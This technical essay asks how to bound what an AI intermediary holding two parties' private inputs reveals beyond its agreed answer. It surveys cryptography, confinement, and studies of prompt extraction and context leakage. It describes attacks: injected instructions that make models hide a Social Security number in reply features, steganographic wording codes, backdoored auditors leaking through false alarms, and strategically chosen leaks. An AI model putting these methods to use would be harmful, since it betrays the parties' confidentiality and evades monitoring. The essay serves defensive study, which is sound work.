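# Verifying that an AI intermediary leaks nothing beyond its agreed output

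## What would it mean for an AI intermediary to reveal nothing extra?

An AI intermediary is a language model that receives private inputs from two or more parties and returns a result to them. Before sharing their inputs, the parties settle on an agreed output, which specifies what the result may be and what form it may take. The difficulty is in bounding what else the intermediary reveals about the inputs, to whom, and by what path.

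*Protocols for Secure Computations*, a 1982 paper by Andrew Yao, describes two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without learning anything more about each other's wealth. Yao generalised this to m people who each hold a private value, x₁ to xₘ, and want to compute f(x₁, …, xₘ) without giving their values away. For the millionaires, f is 1 if x₁ < x₂ and 0 otherwise. Yao's other examples included a committee vote in which no member learns how another voted, and a house sale in which neither side learns the other's bargaining tactics beyond what the outcome implies. People now propose to give a language model the same job, with contracts or patient notes in place of the numbers and a question in plain English in place of f.

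### The trusted third party as a yardstick

If the millionaires had a friend they both trusted completely, they would not need a cryptographic protocol. Each could tell the friend their wealth, and the friend would announce who was richer and reveal nothing else. Cryptographers call a protocol private if each party learns no more from it than it would from a perfectly trusted third party who announces only the result.

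In Yao's exact version, Alice holds i, Bob holds j, all pairs of values are equally likely, and the protocol gives Alice the result v. Let G be the set of Bob's possible values for which f(i, j) = v. Afterwards, Alice must regard every value in G as equally likely, up to a small error ε, and must rule out every value outside it. Except with a small probability δ, this must remain true even if she keeps calculating for any reasonable length of time.

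Information theory measures, in bits, how much an output reveals. The entropy of an unknown quantity measures an observer's uncertainty about it and is calculated as −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible value. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Mutual information is the average drop in that uncertainty when the observer learns something else. An accurate report of the toss has 1 bit of mutual information with it, and a second, unrelated toss has none.

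In Yao's worked example, each fortune is a whole number of millions from 1 to 10. If all ten values are equally likely, Bob's fortune has an entropy of log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, before the protocol runs. If Alice has 6 million and hears that Bob is richer, four values remain and she has learnt 1.3 bits. If she hears that he is not, six remain and she has learnt 0.7. On average, the answer gives her 0.97 bits about Bob's fortune. If Alice has 9 million instead, the average falls to 0.47 bits, because she could already have guessed that Bob is probably not richer. But one time in ten she hears that he is, and then she knows that he has exactly 10 million. The protocol still meets the standard perfectly in that case, because the trusted friend would have announced the same answer.

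So the standard covers only what the process of computing f reveals, not what the result reveals. Two colleagues who compute their average salary with a flawless protocol can each work out the other's pay by doubling the average and subtracting their own. The parties have to decide beforehand whether f is safe to compute at all.

The standard also does not rule out lying. Yao pointed out that no protocol can stop Alice from acting as if she held a different number. If she can ask repeatedly with false figures, she can narrow down Bob's fortune with each comparison. The parties therefore also need a query budget, a fixed limit on the number of questions.

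### Why put a language model in the middle

Cryptographic protocols can settle the millionaires' question. In a March 2025 blog post, *AIs as Trusted Third Parties*, Bruce Schneier gave examples of questions he thought they could not settle, such as which of two business plans is the riskier investment or which of two unpublished novels has more sex scenes. A human referee could answer either question, but would then know what was in the plans or novels. Alice and Bob could instead pick a model they both trust, test it in their own laboratories as often as they like, ask their question and then delete the model. Schneier called this "still mostly science fiction".

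Knowing how such a model writes helps show where it could leak. A language model takes some text and gives a probability to each token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of one, on average about four characters of English according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, so "unbelievable" may take several. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), an example model given "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Sampling means drawing the next token at random with those probabilities, so "all" comes up about 44 times in a hundred. The program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the step.

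The random numbers come from a generator that starts from a number called the random seed. With the same seed, model and input, a run that produced "all" yesterday should produce "all" today, provided the hardware does its arithmetic the same way. The system prompt is the standing instruction the operator places ahead of the users' text, for instance "Compare the two plans and answer A or B."

Sampling matters for secrecy because a free choice of words can carry a message. With only those four candidates, the choice after "thanks for" has an entropy of 1.75 bits. The finished sentence reads as ordinary English whether the word was picked by chance or by a hidden rule.

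### Trusted Capable Model Environments

Schneier was commenting on a proposal from Google and Google DeepMind. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) calls the arrangement a Trusted Capable Model Environment, or TCME. The parties agree on a model, a prompt, and limits on the inputs and output. For the millionaires, the model might be Gemma, whose weights Google publishes. They would prompt it to output "first" if A is bigger than B and "second" otherwise. The inputs must be 32-bit integers, and the environment releases only one of those two words. The output limit greatly restricts what can leak, since a choice between two words carries at most one bit whatever the model does.

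Shumailov and colleagues set three requirements. The model must be stateless, so it keeps nothing from one use to the next. The system must have explicit information flow control, meaning a fixed policy on which data may go where and a way for users to verify that the agreed model, prompt and limits are in force. The model must also be trustworthy and capable of the task.

In the proposal's hypothetical example of a system with all three properties, the model is built directly into a chip. The parties would X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints, put it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, give it only memory that is erased when the power goes off, and let it answer only with a number from 1 to 10. Nobody has built such a system, and according to the proposal, all three properties are only partly achievable for now.

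Theory has since moved to information flow control. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) uses a form of noninterference, a property from programming-language research. Roughly, two inputs that differ only in their secret parts must lead to compatible distributions of whatever an observer without clearance can see. This is the right kind of guarantee for logs, tool calls and error messages. Noninterference can protect every path except the agreed output, which has to depend on the secrets to be useful.

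Most of the applications Shumailov and colleagues consider produce a yes-or-no answer. Research groups could submit lists of their current projects and learn only whether they are competing. A regulator could have a model inspect a company's code and databases for badly protected personal data without seeing either itself.

The paper compares the proposal with the two established ways of computing on other people's secrets. In secure multi-party computation (MPC), the parties run a cryptographic protocol among themselves that keeps each party's input hidden from the others. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a processor that shields code and data from whoever operates the machine.

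| | TCME | MPC | TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to | Loosely defined questions about unstructured private data | A precisely specified function of several private inputs | Running any code out of the operator's sight |
| What the parties rely on | A trusted model, information flow control, statelessness | Mathematical assumptions, or parties who do not collude | Trusted code and isolated hardware |
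| What sets the cost | Running the model, amount of data | Size and depth of the function written as a circuit | Enclave size, code checking, performance |

Shumailov and colleagues say that cryptography is better for small, well-defined jobs. If two companies want to count the age groups that both of them target, a small cryptographic circuit is likely to take less computation than a language model. They expect a TCME to run inside a TEE, so the two are less in competition. The TEE would keep the operator out, and the TCME would add the agreed prompt, the limits and the statelessness. In practice this limits the parties to models with published weights, since they cannot fully check a model they cannot inspect.

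An MPC protocol comes with a proof of its guarantee. Shumailov and colleagues describe a TCME's guarantee as "more heuristic and thus weaker", and they think part of this weakness is permanent. Comparing a TCME to a trusted third party requires a function f, so that one can ask whether anything beyond f's output got out, and "which plan is riskier?" does not specify one. The parties could define f as whatever this model returns for this prompt, but that would make the comparison nearly meaningless, since a model that answered "A" whenever plan B mentioned a pending lawsuit would pass. For open-ended questions, the parties therefore rely on the output limit, which holds without anyone having to say what the right answer was.

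Capability was also a problem in early 2025. Shumailov and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash a thousand random graphs of 5 to 25 points and asked whether a proposed three-colouring of each was valid, meaning that no two connected points shared a colour. It was right 35% of the time. Of the colourings it accepted, 83% were valid, but it recognised only 14% of the valid ones. The prompt made the test harder by forbidding the model to write code and by describing the colours as 1 to 3 but giving an example numbered 0 to 2. Models have improved a lot since, so the result is weak evidence about what an intermediary could do now.

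Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, note that the TCME proposal gave no concrete details of how to build one, and describe their own system as the first to be designed and built. In one of their tests, a model inside a TEE held a private document and answered other parties' questions about it. Without further defences, two of the three models tested repeated protected details word for word in every answer to hostile questions, and the third did so in 57% of answers. The TEE worked as intended throughout, but the details leaked in the text of the replies. After extra training, and with a second model checking and rewriting the replies, the rate fell to about 1%.

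Leakage as Yao defines it could exceed that 1%, because Duddu and He count an answer as a leak only if it discloses, word for word or in paraphrase, an item from a list of names, places, dates and similar details compiled by an automatic detector. Details the detector missed never count, so Duddu and He call their figures a lower bound on the true leakage. A reply that made one diagnosis more likely than another without disclosing a listed item would not count either, although Yao's definition treats any shift in the odds beyond what the result implies as a failure.

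### The confinement problem

Computer security has a version of this question that fits a language model better than the millionaires' problem does, because it starts from a program that may be trying to leak. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) asks how a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's service program can make sure that the program passes nothing to its owner. Lampson noted that a service that does its job badly leaves wrong results as evidence, while one that leaks generally leaves no sign.

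Lampson's simplest examples are a program that stores the data until its owner calls it and one that writes the data to a file. A subtler program can encode data in the amount of the bill, since its owner must receive a copy. It can also vary its load on the machine, so that another program can read the data from the changes in speed. Lampson reserved the name covert channel for paths like this last one, which nobody intended for communication, and called the bill a legitimate channel. Later writers often use covert channel for any path that carries information it was not meant to carry, including the bill.

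Lampson stated the statelessness requirement half a century earlier, when he wrote that a confined program must be memoryless. He proposed masking to prevent leaks through the bill and the machine load. In masking, the customer, rather than the program, determines what goes into each channel. The customer works out the bill from published prices, and the service can accept it or refuse the job. Where masking takes too many resources, the customer can settle for a limit on how much information the channel can carry. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

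In one respect, an AI intermediary is harder to confine than Lampson's service, which returned its output to the customer who already owned the data. The intermediary's answer goes to people who do not own all the data and may want more of it. Masking cannot help with that answer, since a party who could determine it in advance would not need to ask. The remaining option is to limit how much the answer can reveal.

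Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that even a tight bound on leakage may protect less than it seems to. An ordinary program doesn't select which part of a customer's record to leak according to the harm it would do. A capable learnt agent can work out which single fact would do the most damage and use all the bits it can leak to reveal that fact, if the recipient can guess which fact it would choose. Whether someone has a certain diagnosis is at most one bit of information, and if one patient in a hundred has it, the entropy is only 0.08 bits.

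A limit on leaked bits therefore limits harm only if the sender is not strategic, the sender and recipient have no shared sense of which fact matters, or the channel carries less than the entropy of the most harmful fact. The argument is conceptual and has not been tested by experiment. Schroeder de Witt accepts that the ordinary reasoning still works when the harm is spread over a long document, such as a codebase or a customer list. For a medical or security question, the argument is a serious objection to treating "only one bit" as harmless.

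### Who could leak, and by what route

The most obvious threat is the other party, who supplies part of the input and perhaps the question. *Auditor in a Box* (Rinberg, 2026) assumes that each of the two parties would like to learn more than the agreed output but does not want to be caught trying. If the model's weights are public, either party can practise extracting extra information from an identical copy, in private and for as long as they like.

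Whoever runs the machine, often several companies, may also be able to see the data. Cohere's *Security Model* lists an infrastructure provider, a serving platform, a model provider and a service operator. An ordinary request passes through all of them, and each could access its contents. Without special hardware protection, the infrastructure provider can read anything in the machine's memory.

Even a model's maker who is nowhere near the machine could have trained in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that some trigger sets off. Shumailov and colleagues assume that somebody has vetted the model for backdoors. A backdoor is useful to the maker only if some output reaches the maker or an accomplice, but a reader's comment on Rinberg's post describes how a single false alarm could be enough. An untrusted auditing model could raise one whenever it detected some unrelated fact about a company's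 research. The company would win its appeal, but the alarm would already have revealed the fact.

Finally, the model may leak information without any outsider having planned it, either because it misjudges what is confidential or because training has left it with aims of its own. Schroeder de Witt notes that learnt agents generally have no complete specification to certify them against.

Whoever is responsible, information can leak through the answer itself. Even an honest answer may reveal too much, as it did to Alice with her 9 million. Information can also leak through the wording. "Plan A is riskier" and "Of the two, A carries more risk" give the same verdict, but a sender and recipient who have agreed on a code can use the difference to pass an extra bit. Hiding information in an ordinary-looking message is called steganography.

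Side channels leak information through how a computation runs. A longer answer takes longer to write, so an observer who times it learns something about its length without reading it. Duddu and He addressed this by making their model produce a fixed number of tokens every time and discarding the padding. The bill can also leak information, as Lampson noted. OpenAI says that its reasoning models write tokens the user never sees and that it charges for them as output. The price of a one-word reply can therefore vary with how much the model wrote before reaching it, which may depend on the secrets.

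Retained data can leak information even after the exchange has ended. Running a model does not by itself change its weights, so the risk lies mainly in the software around it: request logs, saved conversations, the unseen reasoning, and caches that keep processed input for reuse. Deleting the model, as Schneier suggested, would not delete any of these.

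## Is it enough to tell the model to keep a secret?

The easiest safeguard is to tell the model in the system prompt not to reveal what the parties have given it. The model receives that instruction, both parties' documents and the question as one stream of tokens, so the secret is safe only as long as the model follows the instruction. Since 2023, researchers have been measuring how reliably models follow such instructions.

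### Recovering hidden prompts

The early tests used the system prompt as the secret. Companies often treat their system prompts as confidential, and a tester who wrote the prompt can check how much of it the model reveals. Prompt extraction means recovering hidden text in a model's input from its answers, and that text could equally be Alice's business plan.

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito carried out the first systematic study of prompt extraction, *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023). They sent simple text requests to 11 models, whose prompts came from three sources, and recovered those prompts with high probability. They also tested a filter that blanked any answer repeating five words in a row from the prompt, but it failed when answers gave the same content in an altered form.

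Later attacks recovered secret prompts without asking for them. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) trained a second model to reconstruct the prompt from the probabilities that the target gave to each possible next token. Against Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, this recovered 27% of prompts exactly. It needed access to the probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) removed that requirement by reconstructing prompts from the text of the model's answers to ordinary questions. Telling the model to refuse requests for its prompt does not stop these attacks, because the attacker never makes such a request.

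In *Just Ask* (2026), Zheng, Wu and colleagues had an AI agent try a range of approaches to extract the prompts of 41 more recent commercial models through their public interfaces. They report success on all 41, and a single request was enough for 33 of them. These results should be discounted somewhat, because outsiders don't know the real prompt of most of these models, so Zheng and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts gave matching results. Only 2% of the recovered prompts were word for word. Another 68% contained little beyond the model's identity and general advice to be helpful and harmless, which a model might well produce from its training alone.

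Their smaller test on four models is better evidence, because they wrote the prompts themselves. They scored each extracted text by how closely its meaning matched that of the real prompt, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | No defence | Told not to reveal the prompt | Told about known attacks as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
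| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The plain instruction, which is the one most people would think to write, lowered the average score by only 6% and made no difference for Claude Opus 4.5. A long instruction describing the known attacks and how to respond to them lowered it by 18%. It's hard to say how much secret text a score of 0.587 represents, since any two texts on the same subject will resemble each other somewhat, but the columns can be compared with each other. Developers can also put a decoy prompt in front of the real one. *PSM* (2025) compares its own method with this defence.

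Restricting what the user sees looks more promising. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran an older attack against 150 prompts of about 100 to more than 4,000 tokens. The attack recovered less when prompts were longer and more structured. It also recovered less when the service returned only the final answer, without the model's reasoning or tool calls, which is encouraging for an intermediary with a narrow agreed output. But some of the decline was specific to the old attack, and Li and colleagues then built a new one that outperformed earlier attacks on both chatbots and agents.

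### Saying something useful without saying too much

A model can protect a system prompt by never mentioning it. An intermediary has a harder task, because its answer has to depend on the secrets. *SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026) tests a simple version of this task with a word game based on the party game The Chameleon.

The model sees a category, a list of 10 to 12 words and one secret word from the list, and writes a message of up to five words. An ally who knows the secret word has to pick out that message from five decoys generated without access to the secret. An eavesdropper sees only the category, the list and the message, and has to guess the word. If the secret is "dog" in a list of animals, the message "fetch" is easy for the ally to identify but also gives the word away to the eavesdropper. For "hat", the message "rabbit" works much better, because someone who already has a hat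 in mind will think of a magician.

Three other language models play the ally and the eavesdropper, and Avsian and Heck average the results. They calculate utility from the probability that the ally gives to the right message, and leakage from the probability that the eavesdropper gives to the right word. They rescale each probability p as (p − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n), where n is the number of options, so that blind guessing scores 0 and certainty scores 100%. Anything below chance counts as 0. If the eavesdropper gives the right word out of twelve a probability of one half, leakage is 45%. This percentage measures guessing success, not bits of information. The combined score for a message is its utility multiplied by (1 − leakage), and the figures below are averages over all messages.

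| Source of the message | Utility (%) | Leakage (%) | Combined score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym for the category | 31 | 8 | 28 |
| Synonym for the secret word | 76 | 71 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63 | 50 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88 | 69 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99 | 75 | 24 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92 | 59 | 35 |
| People (best of three) | 91 | 34 | 59 |

Seven of the nine models tested scored lower than a rule that just names the category in other words. Most of them wrote messages that both the ally and the eavesdropper recognised easily. Having Gemma write a message and then a second one based on it reduced its leakage from 59% to 26%, but also reduced its utility from 92% to 63%.

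Avsian and Heck conclude that people are far better at this than models. I'd be wary of the size of that gap.

For each of 117 items, three people wrote a message and only the best-scoring one counted, while each model had a single try. The models were also told to write a message that would "strongly hint at the secret word", whereas people were told to avoid naming its most distinctive feature and to leave outsiders unsure. Some of the models' leakage therefore comes from following their instructions. The trade-off between utility and leakage is better supported than the comparison with people, since it appears across both the models and the simple baselines.

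### Sharing facts only where they belong

In real use, the model gets a long document rather than a single secret word, and has to work out which parts are appropriate to pass on. Most tests of this draw on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that sharing information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. For example, a patient's diagnosis may go to their doctor but should not reach their landlord.

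*Can LLMs keep a secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that models kept secrets poorly even when directly instructed to preserve privacy. In stories about who knows what, GPT-4 revealed secrets 22% of the time and ChatGPT 93%. When the models wrote meeting summaries and action items, the rates were 39% and 57%. Those models are long out of date, but the problem persists in newer ones.

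*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) gives models invented personal profiles of about 147 facts each and asks them to write messages to recipients such as a landlord, a loan officer or an emergency room. A fact counts as leaked if it ever appears in a message where it doesn't belong. GPT-5 leaked 0.1% of facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. Running each of the 40 prompts five times raised the share to 25.1%, because different facts leaked on different runs. Stricter privacy instructions reduced the leaks, but the messages then left out more of the facts they needed.

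*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to an AI intermediary, and includes a set-up where one agent holds everyone's data. It has 265 workplace scenarios and tests some of the newest models in this line of research. For example, to schedule a meeting, the agent needs to know that an employee is busy from 10 to 11, but not that the reason is a medical appointment. All the models were given a strong privacy instruction. Over three runs, GPT-6 Astra included 19% of the facts it should have left out, GPT-5.6 Sol 25% and Claude Fable 5.1 40%.

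How often GPT-5.6 Sol included a fact it should have left out depended heavily on the kind of fact. It almost never included personal facts unrelated to the task (0.2%), but it included 36% of the private details attached to a fact it needed and 43% of the facts that looked relevant but weren't. Contracts and patient notes contain many facts of the last two kinds.

These figures probably overstate what an intermediary with a narrow output would reveal, because Gupta and colleagues looked for violations in the summary of facts that the agent gathered before deciding, not in its final answer. They also tested filters that check or clean the summary. The best filter reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's violations from 25% to about 6%, but it also reduced the share of necessary facts that got through from 97% to 78%.

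Training can also help. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model leaked about 26% of the facts on the CIMemories test before special training and under 5% after it. The evidence on step-by-step reasoning is mixed. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that it reduced leaks in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, but *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) found slightly more leakage from the reasoning versions of two smaller Qwen models.

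Sharma and colleagues had pairs of open-weight models talk to each other, and leakage rose by up to three times when the conversation went from one turn to six. *Got a Secret?* (2026) adds that agents become more likely to share private facts after seeing other agents disclose theirs. Both results favour an intermediary that answers once over one that chats with the parties.

### Why a low leak rate is not a bound

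Even if a model passed all of these tests without a leak, the parties couldn't treat that as a limit on what it reveals. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this most clearly in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*. They gave eight commercial models a random number and told them never to reveal it. In 160 direct requests, none of the models revealed it.

Fairoze and colleagues then made harmless requests unrelated to the secret and trained a small model to guess the number from the answers. It recovered two-digit numbers every time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four-digit numbers, where a blind guess is right once in 10,000 tries, it was right 82% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two of the eight models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, leaked nothing measurable about four-digit numbers.

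The attacker needed only ordinary access to the same model for practice, some answers from the copy holding the secret, and the number of digits in the secret. The figures are the best results over many combinations of request and decoder, and open-ended writing leaked almost nothing. The results show that a model can leak a secret even if it always refuses to reveal it, but not that anyone could recover a contract from the model's casual conversation.

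The instruction itself probably causes the leak. A model told to protect a number tends to avoid writing it, and that avoidance is detectable. When the context held several numbers of the same length, the decoder could recover only the one the model was told to protect. For Claude Opus 4.6, the decoder got 5% of the digits right when the instruction was terse, which is below the 10% expected by chance, and 64% when it was long and emphatic. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily whatever the wording.

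Better training may not fix this. Fairoze and colleagues tested an open model, OLMo 3 32B, at successive stages of its training. A two-digit secret has 6.64 bits of entropy. After seeing the model's answers, the attacker had 2.91 bits of uncertainty left about the secret with the base model, but only 1.37 bits with the fully trained one.

Most leak rates come from a judge, usually another language model, that reads the answer and looks for the secret. Such a judge can't detect a pattern of avoidance. Fairoze and colleagues compared one with a classifier trained on the target model, using facts from one CIMemories profile. Each had to tell whether a given fact had been in the model's context. At the same false-alarm rate, the judge caught 8% of the facts that were present and the classifier caught 14%.

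Testing also can't show that the leak rate is zero, since finding no leaks in 160 independent tries is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of nearly 2%. Even a 1% chance of a leak per answer becomes a 63% chance of at least one leak over a hundred answers. The measured rate also covers only the attacks somebody tried, whereas a bound has to cover the ones nobody has thought of yet. Schroeder de Witt's warning about strategic leaks applies too, because a model can have a low average leak rate and still do serious harm by picking the most damaging fact to leak.

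### When a party's document gives the orders

In most of the tests so far, the attacker could only ask questions. A party to an AI intermediary also supplies a document that the model has to read, and can use that document for prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material the model is supposed to treat as data. Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of tokens and has no dependable way to tell them apart.

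Bob's business plan could contain instructions for the model to rate it as the safer investment, or to include a detail from Alice's plan in its reply. Alice can't check for them because the arrangement is designed to hide Bob's plan from her.

Fairoze and colleagues tested an attack of this sort on personal-assistant agents whose files included a nine-digit US Social Security number. When asked directly 350 times each, neither Claude Opus 4.6 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro disclosed the number. But an attacker who injected instructions to hide the digits in an innocent-looking feature of the reply recovered the whole number in 52 of 70 trials on Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attacker only needed to be able to send text to the agent.

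In 69 of its 70 trials, Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the number openly while composing its reply, where a simple filter could catch it. Gemini 3.1 Pro never did this. Fairoze and colleagues expect the attacker to train against any particular filter.

### Controlling where the data can go

In response, many security designers have stopped relying on the model to keep secrets. They assume that an attacker may be able to make it do anything, and use ordinary code around the model to restrict where data can flow.

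The strictest goal of this kind is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). Let p be the public input, s the secret input, and O(p, s) everything an outside observer sees. A system has noninterference if O(p, s) and O(p, s′) are the same for every p and every pair of secrets s and s′. If the system makes random choices, O(p, s) and O(p, s′) must have the same probability distribution. The observer then learns zero bits about the secret, whatever analysis they use.

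*FIDES* and *CaMeL*, two systems from 2025, apply this tradition to AI agents that read files and use tools. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft describe FIDES in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). It works as follows:

1. Every piece of data carries a label that records whether its source is trusted and who may read it.
2. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label on both counts. It is trusted only if both sources are, and only people allowed to read both may read it.
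3. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable. The model that plans the work sees the variable's name but not its contents.
4. If the planner needs to know something about the contents, it can put a question to a separate model that has no tools and must answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. It can also choose to read the contents, but then the whole conversation takes on the stricter label.
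5. Before each tool call, a fixed program checks the labels against a policy. It might block an email containing data that the recipient may not read, or a payment that an untrusted document prompted.

The check in the last step involves no language model, so no wording in a document can talk it round.

CaMeL, described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted data. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document Bob requested at the last meeting. One model, given only this request, writes a short program that finds the meeting notes, has a second model extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the file and sends it. The second model has no access to tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy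 before every tool call.

A malicious sentence in the meeting notes can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never received the notes. The sentence might still cause the second model to extract the wrong address. The interpreter would have a record that the address came from the notes, and the policy could block sending a confidential file there or require the user's approval first.

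This protection reduces the number of tasks an agent can complete. On AgentDojo, a standard set of office-style tasks with injection attacks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an agent without defences. An earlier version completed 67%. FIDES also has to abandon tasks that it can't finish without breaking a policy, and how many it completes depends on how well the planning model handles variables it can't read.

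### Why two secrets need a deliberate release

Neither system can give an AI intermediary strict noninterference, because the agreed output has to depend on the secrets. If some change to Bob's plan would change the answer from "A" to "B", then what Alice sees depends on Bob's secret, which strict noninterference forbids.

The labels have the same problem. Only Alice may read her plan and only Bob may read his, so under the rule for combining data, nobody may read a comparison of the two. Somebody has to override the label to release the answer. This deliberate release of an agreed part of the secret data is called declassification.

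Sabelfeld and Myers give a precise version in *A Model for Delimited Release* (2003). The parties specify what may be released, and two secrets have to look the same to the observer only if they agree on that part. In the millionaires' example, if Alice has 6 million, she must see the same thing whether Bob has 7 million or 10 million, because he is richer either way. She may see something different if he has 3 million. This is close to Yao's requirement, stated for programs in general.

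Flow control can keep the parties' data out of emails, logs and tool calls, and limit its exit to one declassified value, but it can't ensure that this value is correct. Debenedetti and colleagues say that CaMeL doesn't defend against injected text that merely changes what a model writes, such as a false summary of an email, as long as no data goes anywhere it shouldn't. This gap is serious for an intermediary, whose entire job is to write an answer based on two untrusted documents. If Bob uses his document to take control of the model that compares the plans, he can make the declassified answer whatever he wants, including a signal about Alice's plan. The number of different answers that the release step allows limits the damage.

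## How much can a short agreed answer give away?

The fewer answers a model can give, the less it can reveal through them. Suppose a small program outside the model releases the model's output if it is on a list of permitted answers, and releases a fixed refusal otherwise. If the recipient can see N different results, counting the refusal, one run reveals on average at most log₂ N bits about the secrets.

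### The limit for one answer

Write S for the secrets and Y for the released answer. The mutual information between them is the entropy of the answer minus the entropy it would still have for someone who already knew the secrets:

I(S; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | S) ≤ H(Y) ≤ log₂ N

The first inequality holds because the subtracted term can't be negative. The second holds because a quantity with N possible values has the most entropy when all N are equally likely, and that entropy is log₂ N. The argument assumes nothing about the model, so the limit holds even if the model contains a backdoor or Bob's document has taken control of it. Adding random noise to the answers can reduce the leakage but can't push it above the limit.

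If the millionaires' program can refuse as well as answer "first" or "second", N is 3 and the limit rises from 1 bit to 1.58 bits. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) applies the same argument to an AI agent's tool requests. A filter passes D declared kinds of request and turns everything else into a refusal, so each request carries at most log₂(D + 1) bits.

The limit applies only on average, so an unlikely answer can reveal more. When Alice has 9 million, a two-word output gives her all 3.3 bits of Bob's fortune one time in ten, when he has 10 million, and only 0.15 bits the rest of the time. Large revelations have to be rare for the average to stay low, but a low average doesn't protect Bob when one happens.

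### When the average misleads

Quantitative information flow is the branch of computer security that measures how much a program reveals about its secret inputs, whereas noninterference concerns only whether it reveals anything. By 2009, researchers had largely settled on mutual information as their measure. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, objected that mutual information poorly indicates whether an attacker can guess the secret, and compared two programs to show why.

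Suppose the secret is a 32-bit number and all values are equally likely. The first program reveals the whole number if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise reveals only that it isn't. The second always reveals the last five binary digits.

| | Whole number, one time in eight | Last five digits, every time |
|---|---|---|
| Average leakage (mutual information) | 4.2 bits | 5 bits |
| Chance of then guessing the secret in one try | 1 in 8 | 1 in 134 million |
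| Min-entropy leakage | 29 bits | 5 bits |

The first program looks slightly safer by the average, yet it gives the secret away completely one time in eight.

Smith's alternative, min-entropy leakage, is the number of times the chance that an attacker's best single guess is right doubles when the attacker sees the output. Before either program runs, that chance is 1 in 4.3 billion. The first program doubles it about 29 times and the second five times.

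The log₂ N limit holds for this measure too. For any one permitted answer, the probability that it comes up and the attacker then guesses correctly is at most the probability of the most likely secret. Adding up all N answers therefore gives the attacker at most N times the chance of guessing correctly that they had before seeing the answer. The first program leaks 29 bits only because it has more than half a billion possible outputs, so counting them would have shown that a leak this large was possible.

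An attacker may need only part of the secret, or a close guess at it. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) describes the "miracle" theorem, which covers these cases. It shows that leakage for any other guessing goal can't exceed the highest min-entropy leakage the system can have under any starting beliefs. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) studies a closely related worst-case measure, and shows that keeping it small is a stricter requirement than keeping mutual information small.

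So with two permitted answers, the attacker's expected success at any such goal can at most double. But doubling a 50% chance gives certainty, so a single bit can settle an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

### Fixed lists and free text

The limit depends entirely on the form of the agreed output. The last row of this table assumes a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

| Agreed output | Possible answers | Limit per run |
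|---|---|---|
| "First" or "second" | 2 | 1 bit |
| True, false, unsure or error | 4 | 2 bits |
| A number from 1 to 10 | 10 | 3.3 bits |
| Five separate verdicts, each with four options | 1,024 | 10 bits |
| 100 tokens of free text | 10⁵⁰⁰ | 1,661 bits |

Each token of free text multiplies the number of possible answers by the size of the vocabulary, so the limit in bits grows in proportion to the length. In principle, 100 tokens could carry six 256-bit encryption keys. Text that has to read like ordinary English can carry less, but still a lot. The choice of word after "thanks for" in the earlier example had 1.75 bits of entropy, and at that rate 100 words would carry 175 bits. A canonical interface, which replaces each message with a standard form from a fixed list, makes the possible answers countable again.

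FIDES, Microsoft's agent system, uses labels that account for how much information each type of output can carry. Costa and colleagues rank true-or-false answers lowest, choices from a fixed list higher and free text highest. They enforce the type with constrained decoding, which prevents the model from choosing any token that would break the required format. A policy can then accept a true-or-false answer from an untrusted document but block a sentence from the same document.

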